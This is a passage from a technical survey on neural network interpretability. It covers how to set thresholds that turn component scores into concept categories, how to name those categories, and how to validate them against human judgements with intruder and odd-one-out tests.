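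Positions in SemanticLens depend on similarity as measured by the second network, which may differ from how the first one uses its neurons. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. These are similar in meaning and would lie close together on the map, but a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may treat them very differently.

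## Setting the threshold that turns scores into categories

A score ranks inputs but does not sort them into categories. If a component matches "striped", a zebra may score 3.1, a tabby cat 1.8 and a ploughed field 1.2, but these scores alone do not determine which inputs count as striped. The analyst has to choose a cut-off, so the recovered category depends on that choice as well as on the component's direction.

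Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept that pass the threshold, and precision is the share of passing inputs that have the concept. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, but it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

### Why rare concepts need strict cuts

Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs, or 5%, have a concept. Their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the other 9,500 have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.

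| Cut | Members that pass | Others that pass | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 421 | 1,507 | 84% | 22% |
| 2 | 250 | 216 | 50% | 54% |
| 3 | 79 | 13 | 16% | 86% |

A cut of 1 lies halfway between the two means, and 16% of non-members pass it. Because non-members outnumber members 19 to 1, most of the inputs in the recovered category are non-members. If half of the inputs had the concept, the same cut on the same scores would have a precision of 84%. If only 1% had it, even a cut of 3 would have a precision of 54%.

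Testing a component on a balanced collection, say 100 striped and 100 plain photographs, can overstate its precision. In that test, 84% of the photographs above a cut of 1 would be striped, but in the full collection just over one in five would be.

Overall accuracy is misleading too. The cut of 1 misclassifies 1,586 inputs, while declaring that no input has the concept misclassifies only 500. The cut with the fewest errors is about 2.47, where an input with that score is equally likely to be a member or not, but it still misses 341 of the 500 members. No cut can separate members from non-members without errors, because their scores overlap.

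Precision matters more when choosing clear examples to name a component, and recall matters more when searching for every mislabelled photograph. A common compromise is to choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here the F1 score peaks at about 0.52, near a threshold of 2.

Assuming normal distributions is a simplification, but it has some support. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, grouped the activations of neurons in a Llama model by the topic or sentiment of the text. For over 90% of neurons in every dataset, the share of activations below any value was within 10 percentage points of what a normal distribution predicts. That tolerance is too loose to support the assumption for strict cuts, which depend on the far end of the distribution. If 1% of the non-members scored above 3, instead of the predicted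 0.135%, precision at that cut would fall from 86% to about 45%.

### Cutting at a fixed quantile

The simplest rule is to fix the share of scores that pass. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that 0.5% of the unit's activations, across all positions in all images, exceed it. The rule needs no labels and works whatever the scale of the scores. Applied to the 10,000 inputs above, it would select the 50 with the highest scores. About 46 of these have the concept, so precision is 92% and recall is 9%.

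The drawback is that the rule fixes the size of the category regardless of the scores. If 5% of inputs have the concept, the top 0.5% can contain at most a tenth of those inputs. If only 0.1% have it, at least four fifths of the category must lack it. A component containing only noise gets a category of the same size. Graziani and colleagues' mask at the 80th percentile has the same limitation.

A fixed quantile also limits how well a unit can match a concept. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all positions and a unit's top 0.5% falls entirely inside it. Their overlap is then a tenth of their combined area, so the match scores 0.1 although the unit makes no false detections. This may be one reason Network Dissection's scores are so low. Bau and colleagues report that changing their second threshold, the minimum match of 0.04, changed how many units counted as detectors but not the ranking of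 the networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than the counts.

Relative thresholds cause a similar problem when applied to label quality. Dorszewski and colleagues kept a neuron's label only if its match score was above the average for its layer. This left a little over 300 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer of each vision transformer, which made it fair to compare how many different concepts the layers contained. But because the rule keeps a similar number of neurons in each layer, it can't show whether one layer has more clearly interpretable neurons than another.

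*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) kept the 0.5% cut but combined many units, which are called filters in image networks. Each filter is given the value 1 at positions where it exceeds its cut and 0 elsewhere. For each concept, the method uses labelled images to learn a weight for every filter. A function then maps the weighted sum of the filters' values at each position to a number between 0 and 1, and positions above ½ are labelled as containing the concept.

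In AlexNet, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the last convolutional layer. Most of the failures involved very small objects or concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfitted.

Net2Vec learns how to combine the filters but not where to cut them. The final cut at ½ also favours labelling a position as the concept, because Fong and Vedaldi gave more weight in training to errors on positions where the concept is present. They did this so that the many positions without a rare concept wouldn't dominate training. For a concept that covers 5% of the image area, errors on its own positions count 19 times as much as the others. An ideal classifier trained this way would output more than ½ whenever the chance of the concept is above 5%. In the worked example, that corresponds to a cut of 1,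 with a precision of 22%.

### Looking for a gap

If the histogram of scores has two humps, the gap between them is a natural place to cut. The worked example has no gap. Two normal distributions with the same spread merge into a single hump whenever their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, even if the groups are equally large. If a concept is present in 5% of inputs, the two groups still merge at three standard deviations. At four, a dip appears near a score of 3, and cutting there gives a recall of 84% and a precision of 97%.

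A mixture model can separate groups even when the histogram of scores has no visible gap. It describes the histogram as a sum of normal distributions and estimates the size, mean and spread of each. It then assigns each input a probability of belonging to each group, and the threshold can be set where that probability is ½.

Adding more groups always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for m groups and n inputs is

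BIC = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

Here L measures how probable the observed scores are under the fitted model, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Each extra group adds three estimated parameters. With 10,000 inputs, this raises the first term by about 27.6, so an extra group lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than 13.8.

The result depends on the assumption that the scores in each group are normally distributed. If the scores in a single group have a long tail on one side, two normal distributions may fit them best, even though the group contains only one kind of input. An analyst should therefore look at inputs from each group before treating the groups as concepts.

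### A complete case: MonoQPM

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, combine dimension reduction and mixture models to split features that respond to several things. They start with an image classifier called QPM, which typically assigns each class at most five features. A feature shared by many classes may detect one thing in some of them and something else in others. For each feature, the method works as follows:

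1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly and whose class uses the feature.
2. For each image, record the share of positions at which each channel in the chosen layers is active.
3. Reduce these numbers with PCA. The number of components comes from a version of the participation ratio that uses singular values instead of eigenvalues.
4. Project the result onto a single direction with linear discriminant analysis (LDA).
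5. Fit mixture models with different numbers of groups to the one-dimensional scores and keep the one with the lowest BIC. Each group is a candidate concept.
6. Assign a class to a group if its images belong to that group with a high enough average probability. With two groups, the minimum is 25%, so a class can belong to both.

LDA finds the direction along which the class averages differ most compared with the spread within each class. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 4 along one axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 10, and by 2 along another, where each has a standard deviation of 0.5. PCA would favour the first axis because it has more variance, but LDA would favour the second because the classes hardly overlap there. LDA uses the class labels, so the procedure is not fully unsupervised, although no one specifies which concepts to find.

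To test the method, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many features were used for both birds and cars. After the split, no concept contained both birds and cars in any of the three convolutional networks they tested. A simpler method, which clustered the classes to make as many splits as there were features, left some birds and cars together.

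Birds and cars are easy to tell apart, so this result shows that the procedure can find a large division. The evidence is weaker for birds alone. Norrenbrock and colleagues used human descriptions of the birds to measure how similar the classes within a concept were. In a ResNet-50 network, splitting the features raised this similarity from 0.64 to 0.70, but the simpler method also reached 0.70.

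The splits also made the classifier more useful by shortening the lists of possible classes it can return. Each list contains the right class with a guaranteed frequency, so a shorter list is more informative. On ImageNet, lists that contained the right class 88% of the time were 66% as long after the splits as before. This suggests that the original features had been adding support for irrelevant classes.

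The number of concepts per feature is less certain. When Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced the mixture model with k-means on the bird and car data, the average fell from 2.64 to 2.10, while prediction quality hardly changed.

### Tuning the cut on labelled examples

An analyst can try many thresholds on a set of labelled inputs, keep the one with the best F1 score, and then test it on other labelled inputs. Rare concepts require many labels. A random sample of 100 inputs from the worked example would contain only about five examples of the concept, too few to estimate recall.

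Labelling a random sample of the inputs that pass takes less work. At a cut of 2, labelling 50 of them would usually measure precision to within about 14 percentage points. But the sample would not measure recall, because the missed members are scattered among thousands of inputs below the cut.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, used labels to find which scores are reliable. They scored every token, which in an image is a small patch, on directions for known concepts. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from inputs without it. But most images with a concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call the extreme tokens SuperActivators, and count a concept as present if an input contains at least one.

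In tests on six collections of images and texts with a Llama model, this rule had an F1 score 0.06 to 0.14 higher than the best alternative. The alternatives included averaging the scores and asking the model directly whether the concept was present. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens labelled with the concept passed the threshold. A lower threshold caught more of these tokens but also too many from inputs without the concept.

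Part of the reason is that every additional position is another chance for a high score. Suppose an image without the concept has 196 positions whose scores are independent and follow the normal distribution given above for non-members. The chance that at least one position scores above the cut is about 99% for a cut of 2, 23% for a cut of 3 and 0.6% for a cut of 4. Neighbouring positions in a real image are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but a rule that requires only one high score still has to use a strict cut. For the same reason, a cut tuned on short texts may be too low for long ones.

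Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation based on attention. They analysed a simplified attention head that reads and writes only along the concept's direction and proved that it widens the differences between the tokens' scores. If a few tokens already score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After many layers, the head attends almost entirely to the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences shrink again. The theory doesn't explain where the initial high scores come from.

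A fixed version of the rule always passes the highest-scoring 10% of tokens labelled as having the concept. It beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, but it still needs those labels. The best percentage also varied between concepts, and Goldberg and colleagues could not explain why. With directions from sparse autoencoders, the choice of percentage made little difference, perhaps because training the autoencoders already removes most weak scores.

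### Limiting the share of false members

Instead of choosing a cut, an analyst can choose how many errors to accept. The false discovery rate is the expected share of non-members among the inputs that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level α:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the probability that an input without the concept would score at least as high.
2. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
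3. Find the last position j at which the p-value is no larger than jα/N.
4. Accept all the inputs up to that position.

In the worked example, setting α to 10% gives a cut of about 3.25. About 58 inputs pass, and 53 of them have the concept, so recall is only 11%. Setting α to 50% gives a cut of about 2. Unlike a fixed quantile, the cut adapts to the data, so if a component contains only noise, usually no inputs will pass.

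It is hard to know how inputs without the concept would score. Local false discovery rate methods estimate this from the histogram by assuming that most inputs lack the concept, and then give each score its own error rate. In the example, an input scoring exactly 3 has a 26% chance of lacking the concept, although only 14% of all inputs above 3 lack it. The inputs just above a cut are the least certain, so it makes sense to check them first.

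Researchers have mostly used these procedures to select directions rather than inputs. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022), Janik and Sankaran tried 500 random directions in a small network trained on artificial data, looking for those along which the network's sensitivity varied unusually strongly between inputs. The selected directions generally matched the boundaries between the classes, but the data had only two dimensions, far fewer than real embeddings. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) presents another way to limit the false discovery rate among reported concepts, with or without concept labels.

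Such procedures can also limit chance matches between components and concepts. Comparing 30 components with 100 concepts takes 3,000 tests, and a 5% significance level would produce about 150 matches by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) matches neurons with concepts using the stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false match by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 3,000 tests, a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.000017.

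*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on independent tests. Tokens from the same text or frames from the same video are not independent, so the real error rate may differ from the chosen one.

### Several concepts on one scale

All these rules assume that a high score means the concept is present and a low score means it is absent. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco tested this assumption on neurons in image networks. They used k-means to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, a program searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matched the active regions.

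Different activation ranges often matched different concepts. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in separate ranges. Another responded to streets in all its ranges, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range. Earlier work on only the highest activations had found 31%. Both figures depend on people's judgement of what counts as unrelated.

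Some ranges have no meaning. In ResNet18, the program gave 93% of the lowest ranges broad labels, mostly combinations of colours, that it also gave to neurons in untrained networks. Yet the lowest ranges matched their labels best, with an average score of 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest. This is because low activations and broad labels both cover large areas, so they overlap easily. An analyst who chose the range with the best match would therefore often choose the least informative one.

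Low activations can still affect the network's predictions. La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. A threshold that keeps only the highest scores therefore excludes activations that the network uses.

Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. For each concept, they defined a range within a chosen number of standard deviations of the concept's average activation. Changing a neuron's activation only when it fell within that range disturbed other concepts up to 25 percentage points less than masking the whole neuron did.

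A range is useful only when the scores above it belong to non-members. In the worked example, one standard deviation on either side of the members' mean gives a range from 1 to 3. Its precision is 19%, lower than that of a single cut at 1, because it excludes the highest scores, which are the most likely to belong to members.

Another way to separate concepts is to require several components to be active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder neuron's category as all the inputs that score above zero, a threshold built into the model. Because that category may cover unrelated concepts, the paper also considers the smaller set of inputs that activate every neuron in a chosen group.

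### When a threshold is arbitrary

A histogram without a gap is a warning sign, but a threshold can still be useful if moving it slightly leaves the category nearly the same. The analyst can check this by calculating what share of the larger category remains in the smaller one after the move. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.2 reduces the category from 466 inputs to 342, which keeps only 73%. If the means were four standard deviations apart, raising the threshold from 3 to 3.2 would keep 92%.

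The name of the category may also change with the threshold. La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50% and labelled 100 neurons at each step. As the threshold fell, more of the labels were colours and fewer were objects. If a component matches "car" at one threshold and "grey" at another, the analyst should report both.

Some concepts are graded. A photograph can be more or less bright and a review more or less positive, so any line between "bright" and "dark" is a convention. Other concepts have several distinct levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit with three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Separating all three levels requires two thresholds. The values of other units in the same study grew steadily as the text went on, so they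 had no natural threshold.

The study also tested whether a network's performance depends on gradations in its activations. The researchers replaced each unit's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measured how well the network performed its task. This often worked, although the results were noisy. If performance holds up, a yes-or-no category captures most of what that task requires from the unit; otherwise, the strength of the activation matters too.

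In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) built the threshold into training by using sparse autoencoders and similar networks whose features could only be 0 or 1. One reason was that ordinary features are often interpretable only at high activations. For example, one feature responded to documentation in Python code across the top 70% of its range, but to all sorts of text below that. They were also concerned that a feature's exact strength can carry information unrelated to its name. The same problem affects classifiers built on concept scores, where researchers call it leakage.

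The average binary feature was easier to interpret than the average ordinary one. But some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the ordinary features scored slightly better. They suspect that the information previously carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

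For a graded concept, it is often better to report the scores or show examples from several levels. If a task requires a yes-or-no answer, the analyst can choose a threshold for practical reasons, much as doctors define a fever by a fixed temperature, and state the threshold along with the category's name.

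## Naming the categories and checking them against people's judgements

A threshold produces a list of inputs, but the analyst still has to work out what the inputs have in common. They can look at the inputs, compare the list with existing labels, or ask another model for a name. Any of these methods will produce a name for almost any list, so the name is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

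### Reading the top-scoring inputs

Analysts usually start with the highest-scoring inputs, which are the clearest examples but may be unlike the rest of the category. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 46 of the top 50 have the concept, so anyone who reads them should find the right name. But at a threshold of 2, the category has 466 members, and fewer than half of the other 416 have the concept.

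It is safer to read a sample from the whole range, including inputs just above and just below the threshold. If the inputs just below fit the name equally well, the category is narrower than its name suggests. If those just above don't fit, the name describes only the inputs further above the threshold.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a version of this approach on the image classifier VGG-16. They showed 12 people a grid of 30 images for each dimension. The top row held the highest-scoring images, and each row below held lower-scoring ones, down to about the top third. Each person could suggest up to five labels.

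Even these labels could mislead. One dimension seemed to represent animals, and its top images were very similar to those of an animal dimension derived from people's judgements. But some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. A dimension for string-like things also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

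Mahner and colleagues had already checked the network's dimensions with heatmaps, images generated to score as high as possible, and edited photographs. The results largely agreed with the labels. These checks can show that animals raise the score, but researchers using them can easily miss that cages raise it too. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for images that scored high on one of the two dimensions and low on the other.

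### Matching against labelled data

If the inputs already have labels, a program can compare each recovered category with each labelled concept. The overlap score from Network Dissection divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in either. Suppose a recovered category has 60 photographs. The collection has 100 photographs of striped things, 50 of which are in the category, and 40 of zebras, 38 of which are in it. The overlap is 50/110, or 0.45, for "striped" and 38/62, or 0.61, for "zebra". "Zebra" scores higher, although "striped" describes more of the category's members. Both names are worth reporting, along with their precision and recall.

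Matching each component separately can give several components the same name. One-to-one matching uses each name at most once and looks for the assignment with the highest total score.

| Component | Match with "striped" | Match with "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

When matched separately, components A and B both fit "striped" best. Giving "striped" to A, which has the higher score, leaves "animal" for B, for a total of 0.8. The best assignment gives "animal" to A and "striped" to B, for a total of 1.2. One-to-one matching prevents an analyst from counting the same concept many times, but it also forces poor matches, so the analyst needs to leave a component unnamed when its match scores below a set minimum.

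A category can be meaningful even if it matches no existing label well. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) studied groups of images from two networks trained without labels. They measured each group's purity, which is 1 if all its images have the same ImageNet label and 0 if they are spread evenly over all 1,000 labels. A group divided evenly among ten labels has a purity of 1 − ln 10/ln 1,000, or about 0.67. People could recognise members of many groups with intermediate purity almost perfectly. One group contained beach volleyball, which has no ImageNet label of its own.

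### Asking a model for a name

A language model can propose a name after reading the top-scoring texts, as GPT-4o did for Musil and Mareček's components. For images, Laina and colleagues used a program to caption every image in a group, then chose the caption closest in meaning to the others in the group and farthest from captions outside it. The comparison with other groups matters because a name such as "organism" may be accurate but fit many of them equally well.

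The researchers tested the names by using each one as a web search query, retrieving ten images per group and running them through the network. In 91% of paired comparisons, the network gave an image retrieved for a group a higher probability of belonging to that group than it gave an image retrieved for a different one. But when all 3,000 groups were options, it assigned only 8% of the retrieved images to the intended group. The names were usually accurate enough to find the right kind of image, but not specific enough to identify the exact group.

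Another drawback of naming components after finding them is that a component may not fit any single name. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) instead choose the names first and use them to find the components.

### Language-Anchored Decomposition

Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), is a variant of NMF. NMF normally has to find both the parts, V, and the amounts of them in each input, U. LAD fills in U from descriptions in words and finds only V. For each class, it works as follows:

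1. The language model GPT-4o mini lists 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Filters remove generic words, near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
2. A program draws a red circle at one position in an image, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, measures how well the marked image fits each phrase. The program repeats this at every position on a grid, usually 7 × 7, to produce a map for each phrase.
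3. The maps become the columns of U, and the classifier's embeddings at the same positions become the rows of A.
4. With U fixed, LAD finds the non-negative V that minimises ‖A − UV‖². Each row of V is a part that already has a name.
5. For a new image, LAD keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of the parts that best reproduce the embeddings. This step doesn't use CLIP.

Fixing U also removes NMF's dependence on the starting point, because only V is left to find.

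The earlier table shows how parts get their names. Its embeddings were (2, 0, 2) for the zebra crossing, (0, 2, 2) for the horse and (2, 2, 4) for the zebra. Suppose CLIP finds "stripes" in the crossing and the zebra, and "mane" in the horse and the zebra, each with strength 1. The best parts are then (2, 0, 2) for "stripes" and (0, 2, 2) for "mane", which reproduce the table exactly. If the list had contained "black and white" instead of "stripes", the same part would have got that name, and the error would still have been zero. LAD always gives every part a name, but a low error does not show that the name is right.

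Akash and colleagues compared LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, three other methods based on NMF. FACE is also designed to preserve the classifier's output. The insertion score is higher if adding the most important concepts restores the classifier's performance, and the deletion score is higher if removing them lowers it.

| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, retinal images | Deletion, skin images |
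|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.254 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 | not reported |

The ImageNet results are for a ResNet34 classifier and 500 classes. LAD did best on insertion and FACE did best on deletion, both on ImageNet and on photographs of scenes. Increasing the number of phrases from 25 to 50 raised LAD's deletion score on ImageNet to 0.953, but people then have twice as many concepts to read.

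Akash and colleagues also let the method learn U instead of fixing it, which turns LAD back into ordinary NMF. The deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, and they conclude that the words steer the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. The words did change LAD's result, but CRAFT scored 0.808 and FACE 0.939 without any, so methods don't need words to do well on this test.

On the skin images, the named concepts mostly covered a lesion's border and the surrounding skin, rather than the interior, which dermatologists examine most closely. Removing them therefore left much of the classifier's evidence in place. The method also worked poorly on a vision transformer. The deletion score was 0.02, partly because that network predicts from a separate token, which still carried the information after the researchers removed the concepts elsewhere. The concept maps were also poor,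 and the one for "large ears", for example, covered an elephant's whole head.

LAD can only find concepts on its list, so it loses the main advantage of searching without labels. It also repeats any mistakes CLIP makes in locating a concept. Akash and colleagues report no test of whether people agree with the names, and the insertion and deletion scores can't replace one, because a part named "whiskers" would get the same scores even if it responded to the whole muzzle.

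### Finding the intruder

An intruder test checks whether the members of a category have something recognisable in common. People see several members and one outsider and try to pick the outsider. The category doesn't need a name, so the test can distinguish a bad category from a good one that is hard to describe. People almost always picked the outsider when tested on the image concepts discovered in the ACE study, and they also did well on those in Graziani and colleagues' study.

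Laina and colleagues showed people ten images from a group and asked which of two new images also belonged to it. Scores depended heavily on how similar the other image was to the group. In one version it was a random image, and in another it came from the most similar other group. A further version replaced the ten examples with a written description. The table gives the results for SeLa, one of the two networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

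| Purity of the group | Examples, random outsider | Examples, similar outsider | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |

People scored nearly perfectly with random outsiders on all but the least pure groups, but often not far above chance with similar ones. SeLa sorted the images into 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet classes, so it probably split many familiar categories into groups that people can't tell apart. A near-perfect score against random outsiders may therefore show only that people recognise the general subject.

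Another way to make the test harder is to use members with lower scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did this for 56 components that sparse autoencoders had found in a small language model. Each question contained four texts that activated the component about equally strongly, all from a randomly chosen tenth of its range, and one that didn't activate it. The two researchers took the test themselves and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest tenths, compared with 20% for guessing. Testing only the highest tenths would have made the components look more uniform. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) tested only the top, using the nine passages that activated a component most strongly and one random outsider.

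Paulo and Belrose also used intruder texts that activated the same component as the other texts, but at a different strength. If a component only marks whether a concept is present, nobody should be able to find this intruder. When the intruder was one of the weakest-activating texts and the others were among the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, so the texts often differed in some recognisable way.

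A judge can also identify the outsider by something irrelevant. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem for a model that predicts protein structures. Marks show which parts of each protein activate a component, and an outsider may have an unusual number of them. The study therefore copied the pattern of marks from a real member onto each outsider. Its automated judge was still right more often when the outsider happened to have an unusual number of marks (48% of trials) than when it didn't (32%). In about 6% of trials, the outsider also activated the component, so it wasn't a true outsider.

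A meaningless component can also pass a small test by luck. On ten questions with five options each, someone guessing has about a 3% chance of getting at least five right. Among 100 meaningless components, about three would reach that score.

Language models are increasingly used as judges because they are cheap, but each model's judgements need to be checked against people's before it replaces them. In Paulo and Belrose's study, scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated at about 0.85 with the human scores, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

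### Testing the name itself

If several people independently give a category the same name, the name is unlikely to be one person's invention. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, the two most common answers made up 77% of the responses. For one concept, 19 of 30 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers are compatible, but they refer to different parts of a photograph.

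Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two people each label 80% of components "visual" and the rest "semantic" at random, they will still agree about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this chance agreement. Even high agreement doesn't prove that a name is right, because people who see the same unrepresentative examples are likely to make the same mistake.

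Ratings are weaker evidence than either agreement or an intruder test. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked crowd workers to rate the consistency and clarity of text concepts from three top examples and a summary, and also gave them an intruder test. Using both is sensible because people can be confident but wrong, as they often were about PCA components in the ICE study.

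The most direct test of a name is to give someone only the name and ask them to predict which new inputs belong to the category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new photographs pass the threshold for a category named "striped", and the person picks 80 photographs, including 40 of the 50. They have found 80% of the category, but half of the photographs they picked are not in it. A narrower name, such as "black and white stripes", may match the category better.

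Written descriptions did well in Laina and colleagues' version of this test. For SeLa's least pure groups, people did better with a description than with ten examples. For MoCo, the other network, they did better with examples (89.8% correct) than with a description (78.3%). The least pure groups often contained blurry or grainy pictures, and a description such as "low quality photo" can be easier to understand than a set of bad photographs. But choosing between two images is much easier than picking members out of a large collection, as the web-search test showed.

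### Compressing a network to match people's judgements

The tests so far check one category at a time. Researchers have also compared whole sets of dimensions with how people organise the same things. In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) asked how many dimensions of an image network are needed to predict which pictures people find similar. They used six sets of 120 images, including sets of animals, vehicles and fruits. Ten people had rated the similarity of each pair.

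The method projects the 4,096 activations in a late layer of the classifier VGG-19 onto a few directions. The predicted similarity of two images is the dot product of their scores on those directions. Unlike PCA, the method chooses the directions that best predict the ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each version explained. The last two columns use 64 dimensions.

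| Images | All activations, unadjusted | Trained projection | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

For animals, six dimensions explained 0.60. An earlier method that learned a separate weight for each of the 4,096 activations reached 0.74, so the six-dimensional projection lost some relevant information.

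Jha and colleagues then applied PCA to the compressed scores to make the dimensions easier to interpret. For animals, the leading dimension ran from non-mammals to mammals, and another separated birds from other animals. For vehicles, one dimension separated water transport from land transport. With only two dimensions, the animals split into primates and all others, and adding dimensions produced finer groups.

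These dimensions show that the network contains information about familiar categories and that a few directions can extract it. They don't show that these categories are prominent in the network, because the human ratings determined the directions. PCA, which didn't use the ratings to choose its directions, usually predicted the ratings less well. The dimensions also depended on the subject of the images, since a projection trained on one set predicted ratings poorly for the others.

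### The odd-one-out task

Similarity ratings are hard to collect for thousands of objects, and people may use the rating scale differently. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and choose the one least like the other two. The same pair can seem similar or different depending on the third object.

Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, present a method for turning such choices into dimensions. Each object gets a list of non-negative values, most of them near zero, and the similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that people will pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

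exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the two dimensions are "made by people" and "animal", with values of (1.5, 0) for both the suit and the car and (0, 2) for the flamingo. The suit and the car have a similarity of 2.25, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The model predicts that people will leave out the flamingo with a probability of 9.49/11.49, or 83%.

VICE learns the values from the choices and estimates how uncertain each value is. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on it, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of dimensions.

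Muttenthaler and colleagues trained VICE on about 1.5 million choices among 1,854 objects from THINGS, a database of object images. It correctly predicted 63.8% of new choices. Guessing would get 33.3% right, and predicting the most common answer every time would get only about 67.3%, because people don't always agree. Over 20 runs, VICE found 44 dimensions on average, and about 87% of them closely matched dimensions from the other runs. The dimensions included categories, functions, materials and colours. The participants were online workers in the United States, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a chef might sort food differently.

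### Where image networks and people differ

Mahner and colleagues used the same method to compare people with VGG-16. They used a larger set of 4.7 million human choices and simulated 20 million choices for the network from 24,102 images of the same objects. In each set of three images, they paired the two whose late-layer embeddings had the largest dot product and treated the third as the odd one out. VICE found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

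Many of the network's dimensions had recognisable labels, such as food-related, round and green. Two experts classified all the dimensions, from both the network and people, as semantic (concerned with meaning), visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing which source each came from. They agreed on 82% of classifications, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones were more important for the network. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from images with text.

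Mahner and colleagues then matched each human dimension with its most similar network dimension, once allowing network dimensions to be reused and once not. The best pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. The similarities between objects for people had a correlation of 0.55 with those for the network. This resemblance was spread across many dimensions, since it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of it. People and the network often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so agreement on the choice does not mean that they used the same concept.

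Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because people may use what they know about flamingos even when judging pictures, whereas the network's choices came from a fixed calculation on one layer. The visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's convolutional layers, so using an earlier layer would not have removed it.

### Human-like structure in language models

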